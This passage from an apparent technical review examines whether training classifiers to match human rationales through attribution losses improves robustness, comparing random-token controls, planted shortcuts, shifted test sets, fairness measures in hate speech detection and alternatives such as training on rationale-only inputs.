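Random words from real explanations gave a little under half of the full improvement. Dictionary words had mixed results, making the ratings slightly worse on some test sets. Shah and colleagues also suspect that the extra text acts as noise that limits overfitting. But the comparison with attribution losses is loose, because their model learns to produce the words, while an attribution loss changes how a model uses words in its input.

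### Planted shortcuts

Human rationales did better than random tokens when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDb reviews and changed the sentence-ending punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them, to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones.

They then tested the models on unmodified reviews, on reviews with the same shortcut, and on reviews with the shortcut flipped, so that exclamation marks appeared in negative reviews. BERT's F1 was 0.99 or 1.00 whenever the shortcut matched the correct label. The table shows its F1 on the other two test sets, again averaged over the five losses.

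| Training reviews changed | Test reviews | Labels only | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Human rationales and random tokens differ most clearly on unmodified reviews after training with the strongest shortcut. Squared error gave the best result there, 0.83 with human rationales and 0.57 with random tokens. The random tokens never included the exclamation and question marks that formed the shortcut, so both kinds of target favoured other words over it. The advantage of human rationales must therefore come from which words they favoured.

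The results on flipped reviews show that the improvement was limited. An F1 of 0.00 means the model got every review wrong, because it followed the punctuation regardless of the text. With human rationales, BERT learned more about sentiment words and could use them when the punctuation was uninformative, but misleading punctuation still overrode them. When half the training reviews had the shortcut, raising the loss weight clearly improved F1 on flipped reviews for BERT trained with human rationales.

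DeBERTa was less vulnerable. Trained on labels alone, it still scored 0.88 on unmodified reviews when 75% of the training reviews had the shortcut. On the flipped reviews, it scored 0.05 with labels alone, 0.20 with random tokens and absolute error, and 0.37 with human rationales. The last figure has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the difference between random tokens and human rationales may be due to chance.

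### Random marks on images

The same control had already cast doubt on gradient-based losses in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) retested HINT and SCR, two methods that train gradients to be larger in the image regions that people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers from the training set, so a model that repeats frequent training answers does badly.

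| Marked regions | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions, chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Even marking the wrong regions gave the full gain in accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the model forgetting which answers were common in training. HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%, and lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the dataset without the shift. The researchers also got 48.9% on VQA-CPv2 without marking any regions, by adding a loss that pushed all answer scores towards zero on 1% of the training data. They recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, since a model that had learned to use the right regions should do well on both.

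*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained a model to answer correctly when it saw only the regions humans had marked, and to be unsure when it saw only the unmarked ones. It also penalised gradient scores that disagreed with the human marks or were large outside them. The combination beat earlier methods by up to 4.7 points on shifted test data. Training with random marks instead of human ones did not produce this improvement.

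### Inspecting the model with an unguided method

A random-token control measures how much of a gain depends on the rationales. Checking whether the model relies more on the marked words requires an unguided method.

How easily a model can satisfy the attribution loss without changing its decisions depends on how much of the model the guided method covers. A local method uses a single layer, as top-layer attention does, while a global method follows information through the whole model. One global method, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which represents the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged, and then multiplies the results across layers:

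Rollout = (½A_L + ½I) · … · (½A₂ + ½I) · (½A₁ + ½I)

Suppose a two-layer model reads "superb western" and classifies it from the marker at the start. In the first layer, both the marker and "superb" put all their attention on "western". In the second, the marker puts all its attention on "superb". Top-layer attention therefore scores "superb" 1 and "western" 0, which matches the rationale exactly. But the vector at the position of "superb" already contains information from "western". Rollout gives "superb" 0.25, "western" 0.5 and the marker 0.25. An attribution loss on top-layer attention would be zero, while one on rollout would still push the model to change its first layer.

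Ferreira and colleagues tested both kinds of guidance on SST with BigBird-RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT that accepts longer texts, training each version with 15 random seeds. They guided top-layer attention, rollout and input-times-gradient, then inspected every model with these three methods and two more global ones, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to the others in a layer and combines these estimates across layers. DecompX splits every vector into the parts that came from each input token and carries those parts through the whole model, optionally including the classification head, the final layers that produce the label.

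The table shows agreement with human rationales on SST's development set, measured by AUC, the percentage chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 50. "Joint" means the usual weighted sum of the two losses.

| Guidance | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX, with head | DecompX, without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
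| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Input-times-gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

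Joint attention guidance more than doubled agreement on attention but left DecompX with the head at 58.4, almost where it started. This is consistent with the layer-by-layer results, where agreement rose only in the top layer. ALTI is a partial exception, since its rise from 59.0 to 64.5 is small but well above the variation between seeds. It is therefore better to use several unguided methods that are themselves reasonably faithful. In tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring tokens, ALTI and the two versions of DecompX did best.

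Joint guidance of the two global methods barely changed even their own scores, with rollout, for example, going from 27.9 to 28.7. The attribution loss mostly failed to train in these cases, so researchers should check how far L_int has fallen before any inspection.

### Forcing the attribution loss down

To see what happens when the model has to match the rationales closely, Ferreira and colleagues used a constrained objective:

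minimise L_task subject to L_int ≤ b

The limit b on L_int was chosen by training on L_int alone to see how low it could go. For rollout, the minimum was 0.032 on the development set. Constrained training reached 0.033, while joint training got down only to 0.064. Constrained training enforces the limit by adjusting the weight of L_int during training instead of using a fixed α.

Constrained rollout raised agreement under every method, including DecompX without the head, where agreement rose from 57.5 to 81.3. This is good evidence that the model relied more on the marked words. Constrained attention again made little difference to agreement under methods other than attention and ALTI.

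The greater reliance came at a cost. This table shows F1 on SST's test set and the average over four other review collections:

| Guidance | SST test | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36 | 90.1 |
| Attention, joint | 94.33 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.09 | 90.9 |
| Input-times-gradient, joint | 94.13 | 90.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.45 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.11 | 88.1 |
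| Input-times-gradient, constrained | 91.59 | 82.0 |

Joint attention guidance gave the best results on other reviews, although most of the unguided methods showed little change in which words the model used. Much of the gain from guidance came from avoiding runs that generalised badly. On one collection of film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 while the average rose by two points. Only one of the four collections, Yelp, showed a gain of more than two standard errors.

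Constrained rollout changed the model most convincingly, but F1 fell by more than three points on SST and by two on other reviews, possibly because the marks omit useful evidence and the constraint then stops the model from using it.

The constraint is an extreme case because it requires nearly the lowest attribution loss the model can reach. Ferreira and colleagues also varied the weight of the ordinary joint loss from 0 to 100, with five runs at each value. Small weights reduced L_int for attention, but rollout needed larger ones. As L_int fell, L_task rose, more steeply for rollout than for attention. An intermediate weight might therefore make the model rely somewhat more on the rationale with a smaller drop in accuracy. The sweep measured only the two losses on SST's development set, so it can't show which weight works best on other reviews.

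Agreement with human rationales did not help in choosing between trained models. Neither F1 nor agreement on SST predicted how well a model would do on other reviews, and agreement on two of the other collections didn't predict F1 there. Ying and colleagues similarly found that several measures of whether a model was right for the right reasons predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than ordinary accuracy did. Their model's individual predictions were more accurate when the explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

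### Using both checks together

An unguided method can also give misleading results without a random-token control. Herrewijnen and colleagues inspected their models with SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution from the effect of adding it to or removing it from different combinations of other words. SHAP's agreement with human rationales did not generally rise when attention's did. On the full *HateXplain* training set, however, SHAP's agreement rose from an AUC of 0.57 for DeBERTa trained on labels alone to 0.75 with human rationales and the attention-mass loss.

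Training on random tokens with the same loss gave 0.74, so the higher agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the human rationales changed the model. F1 also rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with both human rationales and random tokens, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to agree better with human rationales under SHAP. Better classification alone may therefore explain the higher agreement. The useful comparison is between a model trained on human rationales and one trained on random tokens, with both inspected by the same unguided method.

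*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, published the same month as the random-token study, is more favourable to attention guidance. It reports that, on hate speech in English and Portuguese, guidance made explanations both closer to human rationales and more faithful. So guidance may make attention a better explanation of some models without making them rely more on the marked words.

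### How far the results carry over

The effect of attention guidance on accuracy varies between models. Kamp and colleagues trained four models on 14 tasks and found average improvements on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Only 10 of these 27 improvements were consistent when they resampled the three runs, and half of those were for BERT. Results for BERT are therefore weak evidence of how attention guidance will affect another model.

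The evidence is thinner for gradient-based losses. The image experiments show that random marks can produce the whole gain, but they used models and data very different from a text classifier. Ferreira and colleagues tested input-times-gradient on text, and the constrained version raised the score for DecompX without the head only from 57.5 to 64.8. It was also unstable, and only about one run in three reduced both losses. A low attribution loss may simply reflect vanishing gradients.

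The erasure loss of Chen and colleagues may be harder to satisfy superficially, because rearranging attention in the top layer doesn't lower it unless the output changes too. This is an inference from how the loss works, and no published study seems to have tested it directly. The model's output might still change only on scrambled sentences. *VisFIS* is the closest evidence, since it also trained on altered inputs and passed the random-mark control, but it used images and combined several losses.

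For extractors, the closest evidence is a test in *UNIREX* in which random marks did as well as gold rationales, but that test did not include the ratio loss with few labels.

Both checks are easy to add to an experiment with the erasure loss. In the playlist request, "step" and "the" could replace "add" and "playlist" as the rationale, with the comparison words drawn from the rest of the sentence. The number of replacements, the tuning effort and the random seeds should stay the same.

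Keyword lists need a second control because they mark the same words in every request with the same intent. Choosing random tokens separately for each request removes both this consistency and the human judgement. A fairer comparison would give each intent a fixed list of random words that occur about as often as its real keywords. If the real list then does better, the advantage comes from the choice of words. Running DecompX or another unguided method on unaltered requests is the best way to inspect the resulting models.

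## Testing on shifted data and against shortcuts

A model that stops using a shortcut can lose accuracy on test data where the shortcut still works. Suppose a collection contains reviews of westerns and musicals, and 95% of the western reviews are positive and 95% of the musical reviews are negative. A classifier that relies on genre is right 95% of the time, while one that relies on the reviewer's stated verdict is right 90% of the time because some reviewers are sarcastic.

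| Test reviews | Genre matches the label | Accuracy using the verdict | Accuracy using the genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Genre unrelated to the label | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Link between genre and label reversed | 5% | 90% | 5% |

An attribution loss that made the model rely on the verdict instead of the genre would lower its accuracy by five points on the ordinary test set and raise it by 40 points on reviews where the genre is uninformative. Planted shortcuts, such as the punctuation that Herrewijnen and colleagues added to film reviews, let researchers see this effect, but only for the shortcut they chose. To find other shortcuts, researchers need test data that differs from the training data in several ways.

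### Unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests

Joshi and colleagues combine three kinds of test. One uses unseen datasets, where the task is the same but the text comes from another source. They test SST-trained models on Amazon, Yelp and long film reviews, and e-SNLI-trained models on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs.

Contrast sets are built by making small edits to test examples, such as changing "one dog" to "three dogs". Models are scored on consistency, the share of examples for which they get every version right. A model that relies on words outside the edit tends to give the same answer to every version, so it fails when the edit changes the correct answer.

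Functional tests use templates to check one ability at a time. They cover vocabulary, typing errors, punctuation, logic such as negation, and changes to names, places or numbers that should not affect the model's prediction.

Joshi and colleagues tried six losses with input-times-gradient, last-layer attention and the *UNIREX* extractor. They trained the extractor to match the rationales but not to be faithful. They left out erasure because it takes more compute. The table shows the average accuracy on the three unseen review collections and the F1 on MNLI. Training without rationales gave 90.9 on the reviews and 46.2 on MNLI.

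| Loss | Gradient, reviews | Attention, reviews | Extractor, reviews | Gradient, MNLI | Attention, MNLI | Extractor, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 52.4 | 50.3 | 44.2 |
| Squared error | 90.9 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| Huber loss | 91.5 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 46.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 91.5 | 93.4 | 81.5 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 40.9 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 92.7 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 46.6 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
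| Order loss | 87.3 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 50.7 | 44.4 |

Attention was the safest choice for reviews, since every loss used with it improved on ordinary training by at least 2.5 points. Gradients worked best for inference. On reviews, the extractor did worse than training without rationales for four of the six losses, perhaps because faithfulness training was missing.

No loss was best everywhere. Absolute error worked best on reviews with all three methods. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it is strict enough to teach the model something but still lets marked words differ in importance. The order loss was the worst choice for gradients on reviews but the best on MNLI.

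A gap of a few points between losses may reflect the weight of the loss or chance, so these differences call for caution. With the settings used here, the Huber loss equals half the squared error, because all the scores lie between 0 and 1 and none can be off by more than 1. The two rows therefore differ only in the weight of the loss, yet the extractor scored 88.8 in one and 83.3 in the other.

Each result is also an average of only three runs. Joshi and colleagues call the gains of input-times-gradient with absolute error significant, but on the three review collections they are only 1.4 to 1.6 standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues used 15 runs and found a clear gain from attention only on Yelp. The evidence on MNLI is stronger because the gain from gradients with squared error is about 2.7 standard errors.

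On SST itself, all 18 combinations scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training. Joshi and colleagues conclude that rationales have little effect on in-domain performance. This conclusion fits SST better than e-SNLI, where five of the six gradient losses raised F1 from 76.2 to about 79.

Results for inference were less favourable on the contrast sets. With gradients and squared error, accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency, the share of sets the model got entirely right, went from 16.8% to 16.4%. On film reviews, absolute error raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5%. Higher accuracy alone would explain this rise, since multiplying the accuracies on original and edited reviews gives 75.2% and 81.8%.

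On the functional tests, gradient-based training lowered the average failure rate with every loss, though not significantly with Huber. Results for attention were mixed, and the extractor raised the average failure rate. Results also varied widely between abilities. With absolute error as the loss, failures on templates that turn a negative statement into a positive one fell from 59.7% to 37.5%. On inference templates that negated the premise, every gradient-trained model failed more than 91% of the time, as did the model trained without rationales. Before averaging, the scores for each test were rescaled by its best and worst results, so a difference of half a point can count as much as one of 26 points. It is better to report the raw failure rate for each ability.

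### Inference with 550,000 labelled pairs

The baseline in those inference experiments was weak. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) started from a much stronger baseline and found smaller but better established gains. They trained BERT on all 550,152 e-SNLI training pairs and averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

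Their attention loss trains the model to attend more to words that annotators highlighted or used in a written explanation. If the annotator highlighted words only in the hypothesis, as in neutral pairs, the target comes from the written explanation alone, to avoid training the model to ignore the premise. They applied the loss to three of the last layer's 12 heads, choosing those that helped most when trained individually.

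The table shows percentage accuracy. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model misclassified when given only the hypothesis. HANS contains pairs on which simple rules about sentence structure fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models.

| Test data | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
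| MNLI, average of two sets | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | not reported |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | not reported |

On SNLI, the model labels about 39 more of the 9,824 test pairs correctly. The gains on SNLI-hard and MNLI are about twice as large, as expected if the model relies less on shortcuts. The gain on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for the number of test sets, and there is no gain on ANLI. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on SNLI rises by only 0.1 points.

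For the last column, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each sentence. The explanations had increased the model's attention to the premise, and shuffling keeps the premise's share the same. But the shuffled targets lowered accuracy, so the extra attention to the premise can't fully account for the benefit of the explanations. Random tokens had helped in the few-label experiments of Herrewijnen and colleagues, possibly by preventing failed runs or overfitting, which are less of a problem with 550,000 labels.

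### Four models on 14 tasks

Kamp and colleagues tested in November 2025 whether attention guidance also helps with other tasks and models. They made 14 tasks from six datasets:

- detecting arguments, on topics from the training data and on new ones
- sentiment in SST
- hate speech, with the union and with the intersection of the annotators' marks
- inference in e-SNLI
- detecting four kinds of phrase
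- detecting four kinds of name.

For each of the four models, F1 averaged over three runs rose on six to eight of these tasks, but it changed by 5% or less in 50 of the 56 combinations of task and model.

Argument detection is the only task with a deliberate shift between training and test data. The training sets have about 4,000 sentences, and the rationales are the passages that annotators had marked as arguments. The table shows F1 without and with rationales, calculated from the published baselines and ratios.

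| Model | Topics from training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Pythia | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.66 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.65 |

Attention guidance improved BERT's performance by 14% on new topics and 1% on familiar ones, which nearly closed the gap. Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit in either setting. Kamp and colleagues had expected the method to work less well for these models because their tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

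BERT's baseline makes its gain harder to interpret. Without rationales, BERT was clearly the best of the four models on familiar topics but did worse than ModernBERT and Pythia on new ones. It may have relied more on topic words, which rationales should correct, or some of its runs may have trained badly. The confidence interval for the gain, 10% to 18%, can't show which explanation is right. It also probably understates the uncertainty, because it comes from resampling three runs, which allows only ten different combinations.

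### Accuracy, fairness and explanations in hate speech detection

A hate speech classifier can learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of hate, because such words are common in hateful posts. *HateXplain* records which groups each post targets, so researchers can measure this bias. They use three versions of AUC, here the chance that the model gives a toxic post a higher score than a normal one:

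- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and normal posts that both mention a group.
- BPSN compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that don't. A low value means that the model tends to flag harmless mentions.
- BNSP compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that don't. A low value means that the model tends to miss attacks on the group.

Two studies trained BERT's attention on these rationales. The 2021 study that introduced the dataset converted the marks with a softmax. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, calls its method Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). It trains one head in a middle layer on the zeros and ones directly. The AAAI paper reports these results for both:

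| Measure | 2021, labels only | 2021, rationales | SRA, labels only | SRA, rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.684 | 0.695 |
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.683 |
| Fairness: subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| Fairness: BPSN | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Fairness: BNSP | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Explanation: token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.122 | 0.648 |

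Closer agreement between a model's attention and human rationales is no evidence that the model is fairer. In the 2021 study, training on rationales improved all three fairness measures but lowered this agreement. SRA greatly improved agreement but left fairness almost unchanged. Accuracy rose by about one point in both studies.

Most of SRA's advantage over the 2021 model in detecting attacks on identity groups must come from something other than the rationales. In the paper's main comparison, SRA scored a BNSP of 0.835 against the 2021 model's 0.763, but SRA's own labels-only baseline already scored 0.817.

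Comparing explanation scores across the two studies is also risky. Both labels-only models are BERT, but their token F1 scores differ by a factor of four. On a measure that depends only on how attention ranks the tokens, SRA scored 0.753, slightly below the 0.778 of the 2021 model trained without rationales. On faithfulness, SRA had better sufficiency than that model but slightly worse comprehensiveness.

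Such highlights could mislead a moderator. In one of the paper's examples, an inoffensive post contained a reclaimed slur, and SRA put 99% of its attention on the slur but still classified the post as normal. The highlight doesn't show that the model treated the word as harmless in context.

Joshi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by marking words that name groups as irrelevant and all other words as relevant. They trained on posts from a white supremacist forum and tested on posts from that forum and on two unseen collections. For each group, they took the difference between the false positive rate on posts that mention it and the overall rate, then added up these differences. Four of the five losses increased the total on every collection. The fifth, the order loss, roughly halved it, for example from 1.11 to 0.56 on the forum posts.

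The marks may explain this. With them, squared error pushes every word except the group names, including "the" and "of", towards the highest score, while the order loss only stops the group names from outranking the other words.

### A test protocol for a small project

For the playlist classifier, four small test sets would cover the main risks:

1. Requests from another source, such as the users of a different voice assistant.
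2. Requests in which a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the intent. If numbers are common in playlist requests, this set should contain just as many in requests to play music or rate a book.
3. Contrast pairs, such as "add this song to my running playlist" and "play this song from my running playlist".
4. Templates that change names or numbers or add typing errors, where the prediction should stay the same.

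The contrast pair also tests the keyword list. "Playlist" is a keyword for AddToPlaylist but not for PlayMusic, so an attribution loss could turn the word into a new shortcut.

If the task involves groups of people, average accuracy is not enough. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) sets out an evaluation that computes false positive and false negative rates separately for posts about each group. Unlike AUC, these rates measure how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the threshold it uses. They need enough examples, because with only 20 harmless posts about a group, one more mistake changes the false positive rate by five percentage points.

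Test sets should not be cleaned by reviewing only the model's mistakes. SRA's accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814 when the 335 errors that reviewers had blamed on the labels were removed from the 1,922 test posts, but removing that many errors would raise any model's accuracy, even if all the labels were right.

The number of seeds depends on how much the runs vary. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest gain worth finding, both in points, the gain equals two standard errors when each condition has

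n = 8s²/d²

runs. Joshi and colleagues' baseline had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on Yelp and 6.8 on long film reviews. Finding a gain of three points would take about 7 runs on Yelp and 41 on the film reviews. Even then, the chance of detecting a real gain of that size is only about one in two, and doubling the runs raises it to about 80%. Five pilot runs of the labels-only model give a rough value for s. If that is too many runs, ten per condition is a reasonable minimum, with the same seeds for labels only, human rationales and random tokens.

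More seeds do not make up for a small test set. At 80% accuracy, 200 requests give a standard error of 2.8 points no matter how many models are tested, although comparing models on the same requests cancels some of this error. It also helps to report the worst run and, as Ghitu and colleagues did for R4, the worst group of examples.

In-domain scores are a poor way to choose among the trained models. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, two combinations had the same accuracy on SST's development set, 92.89%. On the unseen reviews, input-times-gradient with Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged 92.7%, while the extractor with cross-entropy averaged 81.5%.

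The model with the higher in-domain score can do worse on shifted data. Stacey and colleagues rebuilt LIREx, a pipeline of four models that generates explanations and uses them to classify. LIREx gained 1.02 points in-domain on SNLI, more than twice as much as their own method, but lost 0.85 out-of-domain on MNLI, where their method gained 0.88.

Development scores are still useful for rejecting settings that fail outright. The loss with the best development score was also the best on unseen data in four of the six combinations of attribution method and task that Joshi and colleagues tested. For the final choice, it is safer to use one of the shifted sets, such as half of the requests from another source, and to keep the contrast pairs and the shortcut set for the final test. Using the same shifted data for both would inflate the selected model's score and would not show whether its robustness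 extended to any other shift.

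## Choosing between an attribution loss and other uses of rationales

An attribution loss is only one way to use an annotator's marks on "add" and "playlist" in a request. Developers can also train a model on the request cut down to those two words, train it to predict the marks, or give a classifier only those words. Instead of marking words, the annotator could spend the time labelling more requests or writing explanations.

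### Training on inputs cut down to the rationale

One alternative to an attribution loss is to train the model on a second copy of each example that has the same label but contains only the words annotators marked as the rationale. The model learns to classify both copies correctly, and the training loss doesn't include its attribution scores.

In the two-word film classifier, the cut-down copy of "superb western" is "superb", x = (1, 0):

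| Weights (w₁, w₂) | L_task, "superb western" | L_task, "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 0.693 |

Like an attribution loss, the extra copy shifts weight towards the verdict, but it needs only ordinary training code. If training starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the verdict's weight by 0.1 and the genre's by 0.05, so the classifier gets "superb musical" right. However, the genre's weight keeps growing because it still helps with the full review, so the model learns that the verdict is enough but doesn't learn to ignore the genre.

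Ying and colleagues used this idea for one of the four objectives in *VisFIS*. Let R be the marked parts of an input, N the unmarked parts, a the gradient scores and r the human marks. The objectives are:

L_sufficiency = −ln p(correct label | R)

L_uncertainty = KL(uniform distribution, prediction from N)

L_invariance = Σ |aᵢ| over the unmarked parts, with a scaled to unit length

L_alignment = 1 − cos(a, r)

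The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train the model on altered inputs, while invariance and alignment are attribution losses. (The published formula for alignment is the cosine itself, so minimising it would reduce alignment.) The table shows each objective's percentage accuracy on questions about computer-generated scenes. In the shifted test set, the common answers differ from those in training.

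| Added objective | Ordinary test questions | Shifted test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 36.8 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9 | 40.9 |
| Sufficiency, with random parts kept | 71.7 | 39.1 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 |
| All four, with human marks | 72.8 | 43.8 |

Alignment did slightly better than sufficiency here. More than half of the gain from sufficiency also appeared when the program kept random parts of the image, so any comparison needs a control that uses random parts.

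### Planted shortcuts in images

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, November 2026) used the same four objectives and found a clear difference between the two kinds. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained models to name the item, using its outline as the rationale. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the main test set it matched 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

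The experiments used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. The sufficiency objective, which trains the model on foreground-only images, raised accuracy when the shortcut was absent by up to 4.8 points on average. The attribution losses raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 points. The transformer had less room to improve because its baseline was higher, but its results led to the same conclusions.

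Dembinsky and colleagues also tested each model on images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a patch or a strongly predictive background, the ResNet generally did better on the item and relied less on the shortcut after foreground-only training. The tint was harder to remove because it also coloured the item, and in that case the attribution losses came closer to matching foreground-only training. With no planted shortcut, none of the objectives helped noticeably.

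The attribution losses trained plain gradient scores. Agreement with the outline also rose when measured with two related gradient methods, but it rose less consistently with three methods that remove parts of the image.

Faithfulness scores were a poor guide to whether training had worked. With a background shortcut at 95%, foreground-only training increased both accuracy and reliance on the item, yet faithfulness fell for all six interpretation methods. A model that relies on a patch can have very faithful explanations because they correctly highlight the patch, so a drop in faithfulness after training doesn't show that the model has become worse.

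The accuracy gains are somewhat inflated because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the best of five loss weights for each objective using accuracy on the test set without the shortcut. A practitioner without such data can't choose the weight this way. But they tried the same five weights for every objective, so the selection probably affects the comparison between objectives less than it affects the size of the gains.

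It is unclear why alignment did so much better in *VisFIS*. The model there received one ready-made vector for each detected object, so its gradient scores referred to whole objects instead of pixels. The test also changed how common each answer was instead of removing a planted cue. Combining all four objectives gave the best result in *VisFIS* but not consistently in the newer experiments, which reused the separately chosen weights without searching for a good combination.

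### What may not carry over to text

Words depend on each other, so marked words can't be separated from a text as exactly as an outlined shirt can be separated from its background. If an annotator marks "cleanest" in "not the cleanest rooms" but leaves out "not", the cut-down copy teaches the model that "cleanest" is negative. Some textual shortcuts, such as dialect or writing style, also affect the marked words, just as the colour tint affects the shirt, so removing the rest of the text leaves the shortcut in place.

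Keyword lists cause a further problem because the words they mark depend on the label. "Play this song from my running playlist" is shortened to "play song", so only AddToPlaylist requests keep the word "playlist" in their shortened copies.

Human highlights can reveal the label in the same way. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT on both full texts and rationales from e-SNLI. The model classified the rationales with nearly 100% accuracy, probably because annotators followed different marking rules for each label. So high accuracy on shortened inputs is weak evidence that a model has learned the task.

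Existing evidence on text is also more favourable to attribution losses. Du and colleagues found that, on a small convolutional network, adding rationales as extra examples gave only about half the gain of their full attribution loss. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test an erasure loss, which already trains the model on altered inputs, so their results are weak evidence of how it would compare.

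For a text classifier, training on copies of the examples that keep only the text annotators marked as rationales is a sensible baseline to try before writing an attribution loss. This is safest when the marked text consists of complete phrases and the suspected shortcut lies outside it.

### Adding rationales as extra texts, or labelling more

A closely related method adds each rationale to the training set as a separate short text, with the same label as the document it came from. The document stays in the training set unchanged, and the model gets no information linking the two.

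*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared adding rationales with adding the same number of newly labelled reports. The models had to identify from pathology reports which of 69 body sites a cancer had started in. There were 87,252 training reports and 96,679 rationales. Both models were versions of Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts, and one had an extra attention layer that also works on phrases. Macro F1 gives every cancer site equal weight, however rare.

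| Training data | Accuracy, standard | Macro F1, standard | Accuracy, phrase attention | Macro F1, phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding more reports helped more than adding rationales in every column. For the standard model, more reports raised F1 by 0.044 and rationales by 0.004. With phrase attention the gains were much closer, at 0.028 for reports and 0.020 for rationales. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

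The comparison favours the extra reports. Specialists marked rationales only when they disagreed with an automatic system's diagnosis, so the original training reports were ones the system had got wrong. The extra reports, like most of the test reports, were a more ordinary sample. The comparison also matched the number of items rather than the labelling effort. Labelling a new report means reading nearly 600 words, while someone who has just read a report can mark a phrase in it fairly quickly.

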